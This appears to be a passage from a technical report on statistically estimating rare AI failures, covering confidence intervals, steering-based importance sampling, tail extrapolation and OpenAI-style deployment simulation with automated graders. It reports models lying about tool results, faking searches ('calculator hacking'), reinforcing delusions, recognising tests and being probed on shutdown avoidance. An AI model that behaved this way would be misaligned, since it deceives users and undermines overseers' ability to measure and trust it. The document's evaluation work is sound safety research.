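The rule of three gives an upper limit, which people can easily mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators advise companies not to use voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, and to use the rule of three if the side effect turned up only after the drug went on sale. This can make the side effect look more common than it is. If a trial of 3,000 patients had no cases, the rule allows a frequency of up to 1 in 1,000, even if the true frequency is 1 in a million.

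### Limits for a handful of reports

Once reports arrive, they set a lower limit as well as an upper one. For C's three harm reports, the upper limit is 8.8, the expected number of reports at which three or fewer would arrive only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.62, the expected number at which three or more would arrive only 2.5% of the time. Both limits assume a Poisson distribution, and dividing them by C's 5,000 conversations turns them into rates.

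| Reports in 5,000 conversations | 95% limits on the expected number | 95% limits on the rate of reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0.074% |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 0.0005% to 0.11% |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.005% to 0.14% |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 0.012% to 0.175% |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0.032% to 0.23% |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.096% to 0.37% |

The upper limit for zero reports is 3.7 rather than 3 because the table splits the 5% chance of error equally between the lower and upper limits, while the rule of three assigns all of it to the upper limit. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the binomial distribution when the denominator is a number of patients and the Poisson when it is patient-years. Conversations are more like patients, so the binomial fits better, but at rates this low the two distributions give almost identical limits.

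With three reports, the upper limit is 14 times the lower one. The ratio would be 220 with one report and less than four with ten. If the transcripts show that one of C's three reports is mistaken, the developer should use the row for two reports.

These limits apply only to reported harm. If C's users report between 5% and 50% of serious failures, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.012%/0.5, or about 0.025%, to 0.175%/0.05, or 3.5%. That is about one to 175 serious failures a month. More reports would narrow the 14-fold range that comes from having only three, but they wouldn't reduce the tenfold uncertainty about how many failures users report.

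*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests multiplying the observed cases by up to 10 to see how much under-reporting could matter. A developer who applies this to an interval should calculate the interval from the observed count, then multiply its limits. If users report a tenth of failures, C's three reports give a failure rate between 0.12% and 1.75%. Treating them as 30 cases would give 0.40% to 0.86%, which is much too narrow because 27 of those cases were never observed.

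*Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* describes another way to set upper and lower limits on a drug's risk. The upper limit assumes that people have at most one adverse episode per exposure on average, whether or not the drug caused it. This is almost certainly true of short treatments of healthy people, such as vaccinations, but not of long courses of chemotherapy. It may also be untrue of distressed people who talk to C for months.

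Because the reports are what drew the developer's attention to C, both limits are probably somewhat too high, which partial pooling can partly correct.

### Choosing an interval

The formula in most introductory textbooks, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails badly here. For three reports it gives 3 ± 3.4, so C's rate of reported harm would lie between −0.008% and 0.128%. For zero reports it gives exactly zero, with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several intervals on small evaluations of language models. Only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, which adjusts the textbook formula, contained the true value as often as they should. For C, the Wilson interval is 0.020% to 0.176%.

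A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, as partial pooling does. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for assuming very little, and it adds half a report and no conversations to C's record. An informative prior adds past observations, such as the developer's records of other companion apps, which might count as 1 report in 10,000 conversations.

| Method | 95% interval after 3 reports in 5,000 | 95% upper limit after 0 reports in 5,000 |
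|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.012% to 0.175% | 0.060% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.017% to 0.160% | 0.038% |
| Informative prior (1 report in 10,000) | 0.007% to 0.058% | 0.020% |

The exact method's 95% intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time over many repeated samples, and often more, so they tend to be wider than necessary. A Bayesian 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the prior is right.

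After three reports, the choice between the exact method and the Jeffreys prior hardly matters, but using the informative prior changes the interval a lot. C's own rate, 0.06%, lies just outside the interval this prior produces, so a developer who uses it is treating much of C's record as bad luck. Anyone who publishes such an interval should publish the prior too.

### When one user supplies many conversations

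All these intervals treat C's 5,000 conversations as independent. But if 500 people hold ten conversations each, one person's ten have a lot in common, such as the same memory file and the same troubles. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one failed conversation says nothing about that user's others, and 1 if a user's conversations either all fail or all go well. With m conversations per user,

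effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

This is the number of independent conversations that would be about as informative.

| ρ | Effective sample size of C's 5,000 conversations | Upper limit on the failure rate if all 5,000 went well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2,632 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 909 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.60% |

Heavy users reduce the effective sample size further. Suppose 50 people hold 55 conversations each and the other 450 hold five each. The total is still 5,000 and the average is still ten, but more than half of the conversations now come from a tenth of the users. To account for this, we set m to the average weighted by conversations, which is 32.5. With ρ at 0.1, the effective sample size falls from 2,632 to about 1,200.

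Three failures are far too few to estimate ρ. The developer could estimate it for a more common behavior in the same logs, such as flattery, and hope that serious failures cluster about as much. The developer could also count users instead of conversations. If three different people sent C's three reports, the rate of reported harm is between about 0.12% and 1.7% of users a month. If one person sent all three, it is between 0.005% and 1.1%.

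### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

Measuring a very rare failure takes a very large sample, even when the sampling is perfectly random. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% takes roughly 100 billion responses. Several groups have therefore looked for methods that need fewer.

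Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make a model misbehave on purpose and then correct for doing so. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present RARETRAP, which works up to severe behaviour in steps. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most worrying cases in a sample.

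| Method | What it needs | Models tested | Inputs to which the estimate applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights, examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, and an automated judge | Five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | One question, exactly as worded |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | The ability to send prompts, a graded measure of severity, and a small open model to generate prompts | Ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Random prompts generated with that small model |
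| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | A sample of queries and the probability that each one leads to the behaviour | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two base models | New queries from the same source as the sample |

### Steering a model towards failure

The method that Angell and colleagues use is a form of *importance sampling*, which draws responses from a version of the model that fails more often and then gives each failure less weight. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it half the time. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, instead of 1. In 500 tries there will be about 250 of them, and 250 × 0.0002 / 500 gives back the original rate of 0.0001. The steps are:

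1. The researchers record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that they can add to the activity to make harmful answers more likely.
2. To keep the steered model close to the original, they blend the two models' probabilities for each next token, or let the steered model write only the start of an answer.
3. They try different settings on a tenth of the questions and keep the combination that should give the most stable estimates.
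4. They sample answers from the resulting model, and a judge, itself a language model, picks out the harmful ones. Each harmful answer counts as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Harmless answers count as zero.

Angell and colleagues tested this method on 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. Its estimates generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 answers per request, but it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and made-up facts on small sets of harmless but leading questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarer.

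When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. But with that many answers, a judge that wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 would make a model that never gave a harmful answer appear to have given one to 63% of the requests.

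A failure rate estimated for one request may not hold for a rewording of it. When a different AI model reworded the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated rate was 5 in a trillion for one request about making someone feel inferior, but 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. The lower figure is too small to check with a brute-force test. The researchers also used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. This test was fairly easy, though, because nearly all of the 70% were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%.

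Importance sampling can also give a wrong estimate without any warning sign. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, with probabilities of 1 and 9 in 100,000. If steering makes the rarer failure happen half the time and the more common one almost never, 500 samples will usually give an estimate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate, and the weights will look consistent. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights are not proof that a sample covers every route to a failure. The "effective sample size" they monitor measures how uneven the weights are and doesn't adjust for repeated users.

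Their own method retrains the model's weights to make the event more likely, instead of steering its activity. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, mostly by estimating how often a given token appears in a short text. The researchers could calculate the true probabilities of these events independently, though the events are not failures. On GPT-2, for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples typically fell within a factor of 15 of the truth, but training for each event took another 38,400 samples. When the event required three particular tokens, the method used less computing than brute force only if the event was rarer than about 1 in 10,000.

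In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut a text short, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept rewrites in a way that favours unusual results. They used a small model trained on children's stories and measured the text's readability and probability, not safety. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their token events, they found no examples of any event with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

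The developer in the invented example could use steering to follow up its three reports. If it replays a reported conversation 20 times without a failure, the failure could still happen once in 1,000 tries. An importance-sampling estimate for that exact context, including memory, could show whether it does. Angell and colleagues have so far tested only single questions on models that don't reason in writing first. For longer conversations, they propose also simulating the user, which would add another source of error.

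### Working up to severe behaviour

RARETRAP doesn't need access to a model's weights, so Eshra and colleagues could use it on commercial models. In one run, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to a random prompt.

1. They drew 1,000 sets of 200 random numbers and turned each into a prompt of about 40 tokens, using a small model's numerical representations of tokens. A tenth of Claude's responses had at least 878 tokens.
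2. They kept the 100 sets of numbers behind those responses and changed them slightly at random to produce 900 more. If a change led to a response of fewer than 878 tokens, they rejected it and kept the previous numbers.
3. A tenth of the responses in this new group had at least 1,719 tokens. Repeating the procedure from there raised the threshold to 8,118.
4. In the group that started from 8,118 tokens, about 33.5% of responses reached 20,000.

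Multiplying the shares gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 responses. By the rule of three, a tester sampling at random would need about 9,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that long.

The researchers checked the method against ordinary random sampling in four cases. Each time, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, which they could not check. They also measured only very long and very repetitive output, which wastes money but is very different from the harm that C's users reported.

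The prompts are generated from random numbers, not written by users. The choice of small model can also change the estimate by up to a hundredfold. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of very long output was 55% when the model's own token representations shaped the prompts, but 0.9% when another model's did. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a behavior occurs in real use.

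To use this approach on C, the developer would need a failure that comes in degrees. For example, the developer could score how firmly the model endorses a user's delusion from 0 to 10 and extrapolate from the lower scores to the higher ones. But a harness bug that deletes the message in which someone mentioned suicide may produce no milder cases to extrapolate from.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply a similar stepwise method to the internal activity of very small models. They point out that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest events and so return an estimate of exactly zero. In their tests, the best method also depended on which errors were penalized more. An older method that tends to overestimate sometimes did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, as they presumably should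 be for serious harm.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A query that produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, p, for each query in a sample of perhaps 1,000. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the points lie close to a straight line, the researchers can extend the line to estimate the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

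Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have a p of at least 1 in 10⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third for every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. In 100,000 queries, the developer should expect the riskiest to have a p of about 1 in 10^1.8, or 1.7%, which is far higher than any p in the original 1,000.

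The main tests used requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Each forecast relies on a line fitted to only ten queries, so another sample could give a noticeably different result. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have taken far more computing. Angell and colleagues' method could supply those broader estimates.

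Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of a model that misbehaves in only some deployments. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in different fields with different personalities, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In the samples they used, no system prompt made it favour a bad answer. From these samples, they forecast what share of all the system prompts would. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method. If each system prompt stands for a deployment, the method roughly forecasts how many deployments will misbehave from a sample in which none did. But multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do in a real conversation.

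The extrapolation allows for more queries but assumes they are of the same kind. In a sample of 1,000 from the developer's pooled traffic, about five would come from C. The ten highest scores might all come from A and B. If so, the line would describe the riskiest conversations in those two, not in C.

### Contexts outside the sample

The same problem affects all of these methods, and it has a mathematical form. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers two models that behave identically unless a certain trigger is present, in which case one of them is unsafe. The trigger appears in a share ε of the test inputs and at least a share δ of real ones. L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and those without. After m random tests, any method that sees only a model's outputs must have an expected error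 of at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

for at least one of the two models. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that has seen little snow in testing and goes to someone who drives only in a snowy region. Srivastava proves a related limit for testers who choose each input in light of earlier answers, although that proof concerns a worst case in which the trigger is hidden at random.

If the trigger appears in 0.1% of test inputs, a tester needs 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once, again by the rule of three. Srivastava assumes that one such input is enough to expose the unsafe model, but C would be harder to catch. If the trigger were C's kind of memory, and 0.06% of conversations with that memory failed, the developer would need about 5 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

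If no test input includes that kind of memory, ε is zero and (1 − ε)ᵐ is 1 for every m, so running more of the same tests doesn't help. Steering doesn't help either, because it makes a failure more likely in a given context but doesn't supply the context. The developer has to include C's conversations and their memory files in the sample, for instance by replaying them in a deployment simulation.

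## Measuring sampled conversations instead of waiting for reports

The developer knows about three harms in C, the companion app, because people recognised a harm, connected it with the app and wrote in. A random sample of conversations requires none of this. Someone who still believes a delusion that the app encouraged is as likely to be in the sample as someone who has filled in the feedback form. The developer also knows how many conversations it sampled, so it has the denominator that reports lack.

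Something still has to recognise the failures, usually another language model acting as a *grader*. The number of real failures that the developer should expect to find is

expected failures found = conversations sampled × failure rate × share of failures the grader recognises

That share replaces the reporting probability, and it can also be well below 1. But the developer can test a grader on conversations it has already judged and use the same grader for A, B and C, whereas it cannot make office workers and lonely people equally ready to complain.

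### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Sampling live traffic finds failures only after users have met them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a way to look earlier, which the company calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the accompanying paper, set out the steps:

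1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers freeze the graders' instructions. The graders then count the replies that show each known kind of misbehaviour, and the share of such replies is the forecast for the new model.
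5. After the release, the same graders go through real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

OpenAI applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or replies that reinforce delusions, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

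Because the conversations are real, the new model has few cues that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell real traffic from tests, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classed at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. Some forecasts were much worse. These are five of the 20 for GPT-5.4, which the researchers made by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2:

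| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. The actual rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times the forecast. Emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, the two behaviours that matter most for a companion app, both became more common, although the simulation had predicted a slight fall.

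A developer might care more about the direction of a change than its exact size. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations that had previously made models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which a category of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, where no model had failed on any prompt, so they gave no prediction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

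The simulation did not beat a much simpler baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would be more accurate than this baseline, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It therefore seems most useful for behaviours whose rates change a lot, but a developer can't know which those are until after the release.

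The researchers registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release the model.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from chance. The largest errors appeared here too, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's.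 They have since fixed this.

This is encouraging for OpenAI, but it also shows which faults a replay can miss. Regenerating a reply tests the model's weights on real conversations, and it tests the harness only if the simulation uses the same one. A replay that gave the model its full saved history would not reveal the Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning after an idle hour.

Replaying a coding tool like B is harder still, because the model acts on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator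 could consult the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

OpenAI still uses the method but has not always completed the last step, checking the forecasts. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's public safety report on that model, the company had changed its simulation too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. It now compares simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both should largely cancel out.

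OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by its predecessor. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of other models. Excluding tasks where either model showed such awareness barely changed the comparison. Still, replays of coding work may be easier for a model to recognise than replays of chats.

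OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the invented example, if 0.5% of C's conversations each contained one bad reply, and conversations in every product averaged ten replies, C would produce 25 bad replies a month among the 10 million from all three products. That rate of 1 in 400,000 would be too low for a simulation of the combined traffic to measure.

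### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside the company can't sample its traffic, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the anonymised transcripts.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT traffic. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given behaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to base a release on.

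Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one, although the old conversations contained none. This is good evidence that a replay can bring out a new model's own faults.

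Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but made predictions about concealed uncertainty roughly three times worse.

The substitute is much weaker where people now use models differently. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours related to tools and long tasks than for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An outside auditor who wanted to know how C behaves after months of personal disclosures would find hardly any comparable conversations in WildChat.

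The same data can still help compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Their ranking of the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating high-stakes test conversations, closely matched Petri's. The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll also suspect that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as poor handling of uncertainty, so ranking well in both might be weak evidence that a model avoids rare and serious failures.

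### Finding failures in users' reactions

Most conversations in a random sample contain no problems. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tried to narrow the search by looking at how users react. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations and picked out those in which the user's mood got worse. They then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it, quoted the evidence and grouped similar problems.

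Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, and the user waited several hours for work it could not do. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data but didn't make clear how much. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, and it didn't suggest making a backup.

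These users said something was wrong, though not necessarily through a feedback form. Users seemed not to notice some other failures. Sheahan also describes a case found by luck, in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation because it took the distress that filled the message for the user's own.

Twice the usual rate makes the search more efficient, but it isn't high enough to replace random sampling. Suppose that 10% of conversations show worsening sentiment and contain violations at twice the rate of the rest. They would contain only 18% of all violations. The other 82% would be in conversations where the user seemed no unhappier at the end than at the start.

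Looking for worsening sentiment could miss C's worst failures. Sharma and colleagues found that people who adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement gave more thumbs up than average. Their mood may well have improved. Someone telling a companion app about a divorce may also grow sadder even though the app is responding well. Worsening sentiment is therefore a good reason to review a conversation, but a poor measure of how often C fails.

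### Conversations missing from the sample

A random sample represents only the conversations that could have been in it. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and all API traffic. They also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, except in separate tests on employees' coding work.

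People who opt out may differ from those who don't. Someone in a suicidal crisis has a good reason to choose a more private setting. Suppose a fifth of C's conversations come from people who opted out, and those conversations fail three times as often as the rest. If the developer measures a failure rate of 0.5% among the rest, C's true rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 1.5%, or 0.7%. A larger sample from people who allow sampling would not reveal the difference.

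The gap is worse if another company runs C and calls the model through the API, because the exclusions would then remove all of C's conversations. Even without the exclusions, there may be nothing to sample. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing them.

Replays can also miss harms that develop slowly. ChatGPT drew Allan Brooks into his delusion over about three weeks. Replaying a message from the third week, with the earlier conversation included, could show how the new model responds to someone in that state. But the old model wrote the earlier replies. If the new model flatters people more, it may lead some of them into delusions that the old model would not have encouraged, and those conversations don't exist yet.

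Williams and colleagues' graders also judged only the last reply, but a conversation can be dangerous even when each reply looks harmless. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, and their estimates did not improve meaningfully. This suggests that one reply is usually enough to estimate how often a model writes hateful content or lies about a tool, but it is much weaker evidence about harm that takes weeks to develop.

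The developer could look for harms that develop slowly by sampling users instead of messages. If C has 500 users who each have ten conversations a month, a random sample of 50 users would provide 500 conversations, and a grader could read each user's conversations in order. Fifty users is a small sample, but a sample of individual messages might not include two consecutive conversations from anyone.

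### How many conversations to take from C

Suppose the developer can grade 10,000 of the month's conversations, and that C fails in 0.5% of its conversations while A and B never fail. A uniform sample would include about 50 conversations from C, with an expected 0.25 failures. About 78% of the time, the sample would contain no failures, and finding none in 50 conversations would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6% for C.

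The alternative is *stratified sampling*, which divides the traffic into groups and draws a chosen number of conversations from each. If a third of the sample comes from C, the developer should find about 17 failures, enough to estimate C's rate at between roughly 0.3% and 0.8%. Williams and colleagues used uniform samples, but they suggest that future simulations could oversample conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correct for the oversampling.

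In this version, the developer samples equally from all three products. The correction weights each sampled conversation by the number of real conversations it represents.

| Invented example | Uniform sample | Each one represents | Equal thirds | Each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: office assistant | 9,000 | 100 | 3,333 | 270 |
| B: coding tool | 950 | 100 | 3,333 | 28.5 |
| C: companion app | 50 | 100 | 3,333 | 1.5 |

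The 10,000 sampled conversations contained 17 failures, all from C. Each of these represents only 1.5 conversations, so the estimate for the whole month is about 26 failures among the million conversations. Without the weights, the estimate would be 1,700, about 67 times as high.

Oversampling C makes the developer less certain about A. A single failure found in A would now add 270 to the estimated monthly total instead of 100. If the developer finds none there, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 810 undetected failures a month in A, compared with 300 under uniform sampling. The equal split is therefore good for finding out whether C has a problem but bad for estimating total failures.

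The developer can also divide C's own traffic into groups and sample some more heavily, such as conversations with worsening sentiment or several months of stored memories. Reweighting corrects for the uneven sampling as long as the developer knows each conversation's chance of selection, so it fails if someone picks out the conversations that look odd. It also can't make up for a group with no chance of selection, such as users who opted out, because the sample contains none of their conversations.

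### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the grader has been perfect. Suppose instead that it recognises 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good conversations, which would be a respectable performance. With equal thirds, the developer should expect these results:

| Invented example | Real failures flagged | Good conversations flagged | Monthly failures estimated from the flags | True monthly failures |
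|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: office assistant | 0 | 3.3 | 900 | 0 |
| B: coding tool | 0 | 3.3 | 95 | 0 |
| C: companion app | 15 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 25 |

The estimate for C is nearly right because most of the flags in C are correct. The 900 failures estimated for A did not happen. They come from three or four mistakes by the grader, each multiplied by 270.

If the developer knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the rate:

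true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of failures recognised − false alarm rate)

For C this gives (0.55% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.5%. For A it gives zero, but only if the developer knows the exact false alarm rate. If the developer believes the rate is 0.08% when it is really 0.1%, A still appears to have 200 failures a month.

A better remedy is to have people read the flagged conversations, since there are only about 25. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the failures that the grader misses. C's unflagged conversations should contain between one and two of those failures, and a person would have to read about 2,000 conversations to find one.

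The developer could instead run the grader on known failures, starting with the three that users reported. If it flags all three, that is reassuring but weak evidence, because a grader that recognises only 37% of failures would flag all three one time in 20. Failures that users noticed and reported may also be easier to recognise than other failures.

A grader can do well in testing and still be nearly useless on real traffic. If half the test conversations are failures, 99.9% of this grader's flags will be correct. In the developer's traffic, where 25 conversations in a million fail, only about 2% of its flags will be correct. Sheahan found that more capable models were better judges of ChatGPT's behaviour, but failures were deliberately made more common in that test set than in real use, so the scores don't measure how many flags would be right in practice.

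OpenAI has run into this problem several times. The GPT-5.6 system card warns that labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and that the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise. OpenAI investigated one poor score and reported in the GPT-5.5 system card that it came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, a kind of translation its policies allow. The company's monitor for coding agents has a top severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the Astra system card, only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered that level.

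These mistakes also affect how to read the forecasting results, because Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after each release. If a grader misses half of all replies that reinforce delusions, it will do so both times, and the forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both half the true rate. The median error of 1.5 therefore measures how well the simulation predicts the graders' later verdicts, not actual misbehaviour.

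### What sampling costs in privacy

Drawing 3,333 conversations from C means examining two-thirds of everything its users wrote that month, while the same number from A would be less than 0.4% of its traffic. The intrusion would fall mostly on users of C, the smallest product, who also disclose the most.

Williams and colleagues automatically removed account details and identifying information before analysing the conversations, and published only totals and statistical comparisons. These steps protect people reasonably well in a short chat about tax, but may do much less for someone who has described their marriage, illness and workplace to a companion app over several months.

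Companies are trying different compromises. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for customers whose data it has promised not to keep. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic, whose privacy controls had slowed its investigation of faults in 2025, now wants 30 days of logs.

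The developer could learn from a signal without the text that something is wrong in C, and looking across several interactions might help with slow harms. But nobody at the developer could read the flagged conversations to find out which are false alarms. Keeping the text doesn't necessarily solve this, because for some customers OpenAI's documentation provides for encrypted logs that OpenAI staff may not review unless the law requires it.

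The developer could ask people for permission to read their flagged conversations. Some would refuse, and others might not reply. If those who had been harmed were less willing to agree, the confirmed failures would undercount the actual failures, for much the same reason that harm reports do.

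## What incident databases can show

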